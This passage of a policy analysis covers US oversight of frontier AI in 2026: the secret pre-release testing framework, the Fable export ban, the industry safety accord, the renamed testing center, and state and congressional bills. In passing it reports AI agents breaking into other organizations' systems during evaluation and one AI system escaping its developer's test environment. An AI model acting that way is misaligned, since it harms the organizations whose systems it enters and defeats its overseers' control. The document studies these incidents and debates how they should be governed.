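CAISI was a tester in both cases. Trump's order had left CAISI out of the new testing system, but a source told Axios that CAISI did the additional testing of GPT-5.6, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.

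CAISI's part in the decision to ban Fable is much less clear. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job, but he did not say that CAISI had recommended the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI's findings do not explain the ban.

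### What is known about the August framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August it presented the document to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Nvidia staff also took part. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but they could not scan or photograph the text. Axios reported that they were essentially relying on memory.

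Most public information about the framework comes from anonymous sources, who told Axios that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, which would make the framework broader than the order's test of cyber abilities. One source said the government was, in effect, telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. A definition this loose may work for three or four companies that talk to the White House every week, but a smaller developer would have to guess whether its model is covered.

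During a review of up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, access is limited, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part. They encouraged companies to submit nearly final models, which makes the results more relevant to what customers will get.

In several incidents in the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other organizations' systems while developers or outside testers were still evaluating the agents. A review of nearly finished models comes too late to prevent such break-ins. According to Axios, the framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that happen before a model's release.

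### Open models stay outside

The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This makes little difference for Chinese models, because their developers would not volunteer for an American review. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that."

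The exclusion is harder to defend for American open models. A company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed model of the same ability. The exclusion could also reward a developer for publishing a powerful model's weights instead of submitting the model for review. That incentive is probably small as long as the strongest American models are closed, because few companies would give away their best product to avoid a month's delay. Officials told companies that they were considering adding open models, according to the Daily Signal.

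### Attempts to see the text

The order had not classified the framework, but the White House would not release it. Asked why, an official told reporters, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Semafor reported that the administration did plan a public event to promote the framework.

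Protect Democracy requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, the terms for companies that take part in the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, the list of trusted partners and the legal authority for both programs. It did not ask for the classified tests. The nonprofit contrasted the government's secrecy with how OpenAI responded when its own agents broke into Hugging Face. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report and let two independent groups investigate.

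By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says these revealed the framework only "very partly". CBS News reported that month that the framework was still hidden. More than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it (Semafor).

On 30 October, despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September, ONCD refused to release any of the 30 remaining records, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that the government had to provide. One entry is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged communications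 within the government.

The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Part of the framework may be classified, or officials may have classified the framework later. The third exemption mainly protects advice and drafts, so that officials can debate freely before they decide. It is a weak reason to withhold a final policy that the government has already shown to the companies it affects. A judge can read the seven pages in private and decide whether the exemptions apply.

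### Should American agencies test before Britain?

In September the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before UK AISI did. Three months earlier, according to Anthropic, UK AISI had helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before the model launched.

The unpublished framework may have a similar effect. Protect Democracy reads Trump's order as giving the government exclusive access for up to 30 days. If the framework works this way, UK AISI would have to wait for access at least until the American review ends. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments as unresolved.

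Testing after the American agencies need not matter much if the developer leaves enough time, since UK AISI can test a model within days. But if the American agencies use their full 30 days and the developer launches immediately afterwards, UK AISI has no time to test the model before release.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test beforehand. OpenAI later gave UK AISI access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its November launch, so two months after the request Britain could again test a leading American model early. The dates alone don't show whether American agencies had tested the model first. OpenAI's cooperation is also no evidence that Anthropic has restored access.

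The United States has a fair claim to see American models first, since it would bear much of the damage from a theft or an attack. But it would gain little by making Britain wait, because two teams with different methods find more flaws than one and can work at the same time.

### The argument that this is licensing

The order disclaims any licensing requirement, meaning any rule that a company must get permission before it acts, and the White House insists that none exists. When Axios reported that OpenAI had a "green light" for GPT-5.6, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies."

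Critics on the left and right disagree. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gives the fullest version of their argument. It points out that two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, OpenAI accepted limits it did not want. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the system a "de facto licensing regime" and feared that it would be more burdensome than Biden's rules.

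Kessler nearly conceded the point when a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process set out in the order.

Government contracts add to the pressure on companies to accept testing. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts coming. Even without an explicit threat, a company can see that refusing a test could do it more harm than accepting one.

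Some evidence also supports the government's side. OpenAI was already working with officials on GPT-5.6 before the ban on Anthropic's models, so fear of export controls cannot explain all of its cooperation. Developers also have their own reasons to want a test, including the risk of being blamed for a disaster. The government let both companies launch within three weeks. Starks (2026) reported in *National cyber director* that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was still publicly warning against overregulation in October.

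But the official who defended the GPT-5.6 process relied too heavily on the order's disclaimer. The disclaimer only prevents officials from using that section of the order to justify a license. The Commerce Department can still require one under export law, as it did ten days later. From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic needed an actual license to offer its models to foreigners. For GPT-5.6 and the models reviewed since, "licensing" is less exact, because a company could legally refuse and accept the risk, but the word still fairly describes how much the government can influence a release.

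Both sides tend to overlook a practical limit on the threat: export controls cannot stop an American citizen from using a model at home. The June letter cut off Americans' access to Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. A company that verified nationality could have kept its domestic customers, though it would have lost all its foreign ones.

### What a lawful licensing system would need

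A real licensing system would need an act of Congress because an executive order cannot create new mandatory rules or penalties by itself (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power. More recently, the court has required clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims a new power of great economic importance. The 2018 export law doesn't mention access to AI models, so it would be a poor basis for licensing all of them.

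Administrative law would then govern how the agency works. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and explain its decision, and courts can overturn arbitrary decisions. Before withdrawing a license, it must usually give the holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem, though it can move faster when public safety requires. Congress exempted export controls from most of these requirements. The exemption is a large part of why export controls appeal to officials who want to act quickly, but it is also a good reason not to build a permanent system on them.

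Under the Constitution, a company that loses the right to sell a product is generally entitled to notice and a hearing, though in an emergency the hearing can come soon afterwards. Free speech protections may also apply, but courts have not settled how far they cover AI models. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel struck down export licensing for encryption source code because officials had too much discretion and the rules lacked firm deadlines and adequate court review. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. Source code that people write to communicate ideas is also easier to defend as speech than a trained model is.

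De Mooy proposes safeguards that would meet many of these demands without revealing the classified tests. The government would publish the kinds of model capability that trigger a review, as it long published the encryption key lengths that triggered export controls. It would give written reasons for its decisions, allow appeals to another authority and publish criteria for trusted partners. If the review period expired, the company could release the model unless the government invoked a specific law and stated its grounds.

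The last rule, a default in favor of release, would change the balance of power the most. Currently, a company that hears nothing after 30 days has to guess whether a launch will annoy the officials who can restrict its next model. Under the rule, officials would have to justify a delay.

Such a default needs an exception for emergencies, because a model could be too dangerous to release on day 31. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Such a law could still have let Lutnick suspend Fable on a Friday evening. But the Commerce Department would then have had to justify the decision to a judge, probably within days, and explain why it took the model away from everyone over a bypass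 that gave users little more than they could get from Haiku 4.5.

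## September to December 2026: The industry accord and the renamed US center

The administration's unpublished framework covers the weeks before a model's release. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies and President Trump signed a public accord at the White House setting out how the companies promised to control their models during training and use. The same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

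Some news reports conflated the order with the accord. The order specifies which words agencies are to use and contains no safety rules. The accord is about safety but has no legal force.

### The order on the name

Trump had tried out the name about a week earlier at the UN General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then let his Truth Social followers choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

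The White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) requires agencies to use the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants can keep the old term.

For now, "super intelligence" in US government documents means whatever federal law already defines as AI. The definition comes from the 2020 act that told NIST to write its risk framework, and it covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, including film recommenders. Researchers usually reserve the term for AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Because the official meaning is broader, readers can't tell from the term alone whether NIST's advice concerns a spam filter or the most dangerous systems.

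Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. His draft has no legal effect unless Congress adopts it. The choice of definition would matter more than the name. For example, if Congress adopted a definition limited to systems that outperform people, the law behind NIST's risk framework might no longer cover a hospital's simple model for ranking emergency patients.

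### What the companies promised

The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of its text. Six executives signed the accord alongside Trump: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Elon Musk (xAI). Nearly two dozen technology leaders had come to the White House for lunch that day, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026).

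Each company agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. The company must also make sure that its models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
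3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors. It makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve.

The signatories made the promise about hacking in response to the summer's break-ins. Three of the six had already disclosed such incidents by the time of the accord: Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

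This was also a change for the administration. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US center in June 2025, he omitted the danger of AI escaping human control from its list of duties. Fifteen months later, the president signed a document that calls for companies to monitor alignment.

### Who checks, and what happens after a breach

No government agency has a role in any of the four layers. The companies choose their own auditors and did not promise to publish the auditors' reports or send them to the government. By November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press (AP) report carried by ABC News.

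The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the developer's internal team would have to get the fault fixed, the auditor could report that a control had failed, and the board committee would have to make sure someone repaired it. If the committee did nothing, the accord would give nobody else the right to step in. A company that falsely advertised its compliance could still face a case under older laws for misleading customers or investors, but only if someone could prove which promise it had broken.

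That could be difficult, because the auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate "as intended". Suppose a company decides to review one in every hundred of its agents' internet sessions. If an auditor confirms that it does, the company passes, but the auditor has not established that one in a hundred is enough. Each company sets its own limits, as it does under NIST's risk framework.

Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, but they check accounts against common rules, and regulators inspect their work. AI auditors have no common rules yet. The signatories plan to develop standards at their own meetings rather than through the open process used for consensus standards. NIST could organize an open process and could reasonably start with its drafts on testing.

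The board committee may be the most valuable of the four layers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A second internal team would not have helped much if the same executives could ignore it. Directors who hear from the team directly can overrule management. But their independence can be limited, as at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace directors who cause him trouble.

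The EU's code of practice also calls for outside evaluators, but developers send their safety reports to a regulator, the AI Office, which can enforce the law behind the code. Four of the accord's signatories had already accepted the code's safety chapter, so the accord added little to their commitments. Meta had refused to sign the code but accepted outside evaluators in the accord, which nobody can enforce.

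### Compared with July 2023

The companies that signed the voluntary commitments of July 2023 made eight promises to President Biden. Most have no counterpart in the accord of 2026:

| Promise in July 2023 | Closest promise in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test models before release, using company staff and independent experts | Monitor models during training and deployment, and have an outsider assess the controls, with no requirement to do so before release |
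| Share information about risks with governments, other companies and researchers | Meet regularly with the other signatories |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | None |
| Make it easy for outsiders to find and report flaws | None |
| Develop ways to label AI-generated audio and images | None |
| Publish reports on what models can do and where not to use them | None; auditors report to the board |
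| Study social risks such as bias and loss of privacy | None |
| Use AI to address major social problems | None |
| None | Have an internal team check the controls |
| None | Give a board committee responsibility for getting problems fixed |
| None | Prevent models from entering other systems in unintended ways |

The accord is stronger on management than the 2023 promises were. In 2023, a company could keep its promise on testing by hiring a few experts for a week before a launch. Under the accord, it has to keep controls running throughout a model's life and put named groups in charge of them. The accord also adds a promise about unintended hacking, a danger few people would have listed in 2023.

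But outsiders will learn less under the accord, because the auditors' findings can stay inside the company. Customers could read the reports that companies promised in 2023, even if they were incomplete. The accord also leaves out the protection of weights, which is odd for an administration so worried about China, since a foreign spy who stole the weights could run the model without any of the four layers.

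Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI signed both documents. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection signed only the first. Nvidia and seven other companies joined the 2023 commitments in September 2023. At the time, the Biden administration called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and was preparing an executive order (The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)).

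The Trump administration has made no such plan. The signatories wrote only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that Vice President JD Vance praised the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Those present disagreed about what should come next. Amodei, who had called for slower development, stressed that the accord was only "a start", Basu reported. Zuckerberg also called it "a start" and hoped the whole industry would join, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled and said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord is a useful start because a later law could turn its four layers into duties and add a regulator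 to check them. On its own, though, it is a weak response to a summer of break-ins by AI agents, since it relies on the companies that had failed to prevent them.

### The center's third name

The accord gave no tasks to the US government's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The order affected the center because its name included "AI", and by late October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

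The center gained no new powers when it was renamed, and the main duties listed on NIST's website are still those that Lutnick announced in June 2025. The more important changes in 2026 were in who ran the center, whom its staff reported to and what it published.

In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. The AP reported that the department hired Burns and fired him within days. The accounts differ mainly on whether he had started the job.

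The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Burns had most recently worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon, and that may have counted against him.

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and was well qualified to manage government research, but he resigned after a few months. As of 8 November, when the AP published its report, the center had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was also the center's acting director. Someone who runs an agency with thousands of employees has little time to negotiate with AI companies about access to their next models.

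The center receives $10 million a year, according to the AP, about one-eighth of what the British institute gets. Another figure for 2026 was about $15 million, which is still very small for a center that tests models from five of the world's richest AI developers.

### Which publications stopped

The AP also reported that the center had "stopped publishing its research". About two weeks later, on 24 November, the center released its draft guidance on measuring uplift. The report and the release are consistent when the center's publications are separated by type.

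- **Guidance on testing continued.** Besides the uplift draft, the center published practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation.
- **Research with outside partners continued.** Scale AI released the chemistry benchmark it had developed with the center on 28 October.
- **Reports on Chinese models continued** through the summer, despite the pause that officials had ordered in June.
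- **Detailed reports on new American models are missing.** The center tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, but the public learned about this work from the companies and from anonymous sources.

Further down, the AP refers more precisely to reports on "how safely certain AI systems were performing". It says the questions from Congress came in August, but in June Senator Ted Budd had already written to the White House about the halt.

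The June instruction to stop prolonged a gap in detailed reporting on American models that had begun well before it. The detailed reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 date from late 2024, and the center's later reports included American models mostly for comparison with Chinese ones. A hospital can now read the center's advice on how to test a model, but not its findings from testing the American models the hospital is most likely to buy.

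### Closer to the White House

Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices, which the AP did not name. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The ABC News headline presents the arrangement as a fact, while the article describes a request and ongoing conversations. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

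Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The AP contrasts AI with cars, for which a federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets safety standards.

Others think placing the center closer to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. The dispute over Fable 5 in June supports the point about attention. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers thought highly of Fable's safeguards. If they had been able to speak directly to the people who restricted the model, they might have prevented a mistake.

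The argument about money is less convincing. Congress sets the center's budget, and the White House has tried to cut NIST's research funding while giving the agency more work. A leader's interest can help, as Rishi Sunak's did in Britain, but Trump could ask Congress for a larger budget without changing whom the testers report to. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which is welcome, though a tester shouldn't owe its budget to lobbying by a company it tests.

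The center was never very independent. The commerce secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, could already choose and remove its director, and White House officials could stop its reports. An informal reporting line weakens its independence further, mainly because it leaves fewer records. If a finding were removed, Congress would struggle to learn who had asked for the change, and the White House has already refused to release its records on the testing framework.

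Since UK AISI moved into an office serving the prime minister in July 2026, it has continued to publish its findings and has disclosed its own mistakes. This suggests that testers can work close to a head of government without being silenced. The US center could do the same if the White House named the office, put the arrangement in writing and let the center publish its main results once a model was on the market. Without these conditions, the risk to the center's findings outweighs a funding increase that nobody has promised.

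### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the four-member group, which is meant to coordinate the government's work on AI (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, 2026).

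Trump did not say what powers the group would have or who would oversee it, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. By November, the White House said he had formally established it.

The government needed better coordination. The Treasury secretary and the national cyber director had clashed over AI security that spring, and companies were dealing with the Commerce Department, the NSA and several White House offices at once. A coordinating group would need clear authority to give companies one answer rather than become one more office to consult.

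The choice of Clayton also moves AI policy further toward the intelligence agencies. His office oversees them, including the NSA, whose director already makes the final decision under the June order on covered frontier models. Clayton may be able to settle disputes about secret tests quickly, but intelligence officials have little experience publishing results for hospitals and banks.

Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council can recommend policies but does not test models. For evidence on the newest American models, it will have to rely on what the companies choose to share or ask the government for unpublished results.

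## December 2025 to December 2026: Congress, the states and the center's legal basis

No statute establishes the US testing center at NIST, so in 2026 officials could replace its directors, rename it and tell it to stop publishing, all without a vote in Congress. That summer, members of both parties tried to write the center into law. Their effort became tied to a dispute over whether federal law should preempt, or override, state law, because some of the same lawmakers also wanted to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI.

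### The order against state AI laws

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. Republicans were trying again by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. But negotiators left it out of the final text in December after strong resistance from both parties, according to MeriTalk.

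Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. A president can't cancel a state law, so he relied on lawsuits and federal funding. He directed the attorney general to form a task force to sue states, for example for unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and states with laws on the list could lose part of their federal broadband funding.

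A state can keep enforcing its law unless a court stops it, so the order's main immediate effect was to make new laws riskier to pass. Some members of Congress responded with bills to void the order, according to Legisletter's *AI Regulation*.

Trump also told his advisers to draft a law that would do what the order could not. The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. It covers seven subjects:

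1. protecting children and giving parents more control
2. protecting communities, for example from higher electricity bills and AI-enabled scams
3. intellectual property and the rights of creators
4. free speech and government censorship
5. innovation and American dominance in AI
6. education and training for workers
7. a single federal policy that preempts burdensome state laws

The White House advised Congress not to create a new federal body to write rules for AI. Existing agencies would regulate AI in their own fields, with industry-led standards. States would lose the power to regulate AI development but keep general laws, such as those against fraud.

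This approach leaves the same gap as Britain's policy of regulating AI at the point of use, because no existing agency is responsible for a general-purpose model that can break into computer networks.

### What states already require

Three states have passed laws regulating developers of frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers.

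New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Most of it takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 large frontier developers will need an annual independent audit. No other state had required such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

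These laws depend on technical standards that mostly don't exist yet. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. If NIST finished its draft guidance on benchmarks, a developer in California would have a reason, but no obligation, to say whether it follows the guidance. California can also accept federal incident reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has agreed on such standards for frontier models.

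Colorado and Texas had earlier offered companies a legal defense based on NIST's risk framework. NIST therefore influences state laws that the White House wants to displace. Broad preemption would remove one of the main reasons for companies to follow NIST's voluntary advice.

The transparency provisions of these three laws are substantially identical, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI. A developer can meet both incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The usual argument for preemption, that companies can't cope with a patchwork of fifty different laws, is therefore weak against these three, though the patchwork is a serious problem for companies that sell AI for hiring or lending.

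A better argument is that states lack the staff and legal reach to supervise AI companies. Bullock notes that xAI complies with the California law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. New York's financial services department can write some rules, but it may struggle to supervise software companies in California. These limits are a good reason for Congress to pass stronger federal rules, but not to remove the state laws first.

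### A bill to put the center into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on 18 June with cosponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. The bill would change the name of the center, then called CAISI, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which has the same initials.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that the committee took up, keeps the center inside NIST and gives it these main functions:

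- Test AI systems for risks to national and economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies outside adversary countries could make voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests.
- Evaluate American and adversaries' systems and compare their abilities.
- Study and improve defenses against jailbreaks, model theft, hidden instructions and other attacks.
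- Help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, and find out whether companies adopt them.

The committee added work on standards for AI agents, on research into explaining how models work, and on trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, withdrew an amendment on child safety assessments.

Most of this is already the center's job. The most important change would be that a president could no longer abolish the center without Congress. The director would also get a place in every White House interagency process on AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council. Trump's June order, by contrast, gave the center no role.

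The center would have six months to publish a definition of the systems it covers. Developers could read it, unlike the NSA's classified threshold.

The bill would do less to protect the center from political pressure. The commerce secretary would still appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or protection against dismissal. The director "may" publish evaluations but wouldn't have to, so officials could again press the center to stop publishing them. The whole section would expire after five years.

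Another weakness is the confidentiality clause. It would bar the center from publishing information from a company without its consent, and bar federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the company's related activities. This would make developers more willing to share a dangerous result. But if the center learned from a company's files that the company's model could help build a weapon, a regulator might be unable to act on the evidence. The center could still publish its tests of Chinese open-weight models, so the clause could make permanent the current imbalance, in which the public learns more about Chinese models than American ones.

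### Authorized money is not money to spend

The bill authorizes $20 million a year for the center from 2027 through 2032. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but the two figures are not directly comparable.

An authorization sets up a program and recommends or limits its funding, while an appropriation lets the agency spend money. Different committees write the two kinds of bill. If Congress passed Obernolte's bill and then appropriated $10 million again, the center would still have $10 million. Congress can also fund a program it hasn't authorized, as it did in 2026 when it gave the center money although no statute had established the center.

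Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to provide $100 million a year, somewhat more than the British institute's budget. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said in his opening statement at the full committee markup that funding should perhaps be higher still. He also warned against endangering the bill's progress. Obernolte then withdrew the amendment because, he said, nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

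The bill lets the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. The limit does not apply to ordinary hiring, but experts on frontier models are the people the center is most likely to lose to AI companies, and 15 is very few for a body that has to cover hacking, weapons and standards. Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have removed the 15-person limit.

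Even a doubled budget for the center would compete with NIST's other work for funding. The House's draft budget for 2027 would already cut NIST's laboratory programs by about 14 percent. Unless appropriators add new money, an increase for the center could reduce funding for the measurement research that the center's tests also depend on.

### A crowded calendar

The committee passed ten AI and data center bills that day. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, hoped the House would take them up before the Congress ended, according to her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills*. In August the committee vote was the latest recorded action on the center's bill, according to Modern Action, a website that explains legislation. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027 lapses.

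The center also appears in a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act. Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young introduced it in 2024 with broad industry support, but it failed to get into that year's defense bill. They revived it in February 2026, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The bill would also create test facilities with national laboratories, offer research prizes and expand public access to federal datasets. The version before the U.S. Congress, S. 3952, would expand the authority to hire technical experts. A separate House proposal, the *American Leadership in AI Act*, has its own section on the center.

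The defense bill for 2027 offered another chance. The Senate committee reported its version on 16 June and the House passed its own on 22 July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Senators also tried to use the bill to exempt AI from antitrust law, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Negotiators had not released the compromise text by 5 December, so it was still uncertain whether the bill would include the center.

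Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate by September. Nobody on the committee voted against the center's bill, which was an unusual advantage, but there was little urgency to pass it because the center could keep working without a statute.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Obernolte also wanted federal law to replace many state rules. On 4 June, he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page draft. They asked for comments before introducing a bill. Four other representatives, two from each party, took part in the release, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

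The draft would turn the center into a kind of regulator. It would move out of NIST, receive $100 million a year and write binding rules, according to Bullock. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. They would also have to report accidents to the center, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The center would license private auditors, called "independent verification organizations", to assess how well each developer reduces its risks.

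Moving the center out of NIST is meant to protect NIST's usefulness as a standards body, which depends partly on companies seeing it as a neutral helper. They would be less likely to see it that way if it could also fine them. But the White House had just advised Congress against creating a new rulemaking body for AI, and this center would come close to being one.

In return for these duties, the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Development includes choosing what to train a model for, training it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. States could still enforce general laws and some rules on what happens after deployment.

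Lawyers disagree about how far this would reach. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could preempt the three state frontier laws. Bullock thought a court would probably go further, because no existing federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating" and judges would have no precedent to follow. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but said Congress shouldn't pass it with such broad preemption. He thought replacing the three state laws with stronger federal ones would be a reasonable compromise.

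Others were less willing to bargain. One advocacy group told Cybersecurity Dive that blocking the states would be "a generational mistake". Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". Other Republicans worried that the new federal rules would undermine innovation.

On 23 July, the same six representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is based on part of the draft. It would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk. That sounds closer to the narrower exchange Bullock wanted, since it lists the subjects federal law would take over. One sponsor, Erin Houchin,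 an Indiana Republican, argued for the bill by pointing to the AI system that had escaped from its developer's test environment that week.

### Four designs for oversight

By late 2026, there were four main proposals for who should check frontier models in the United States. They differed most in what would happen after a bad result.

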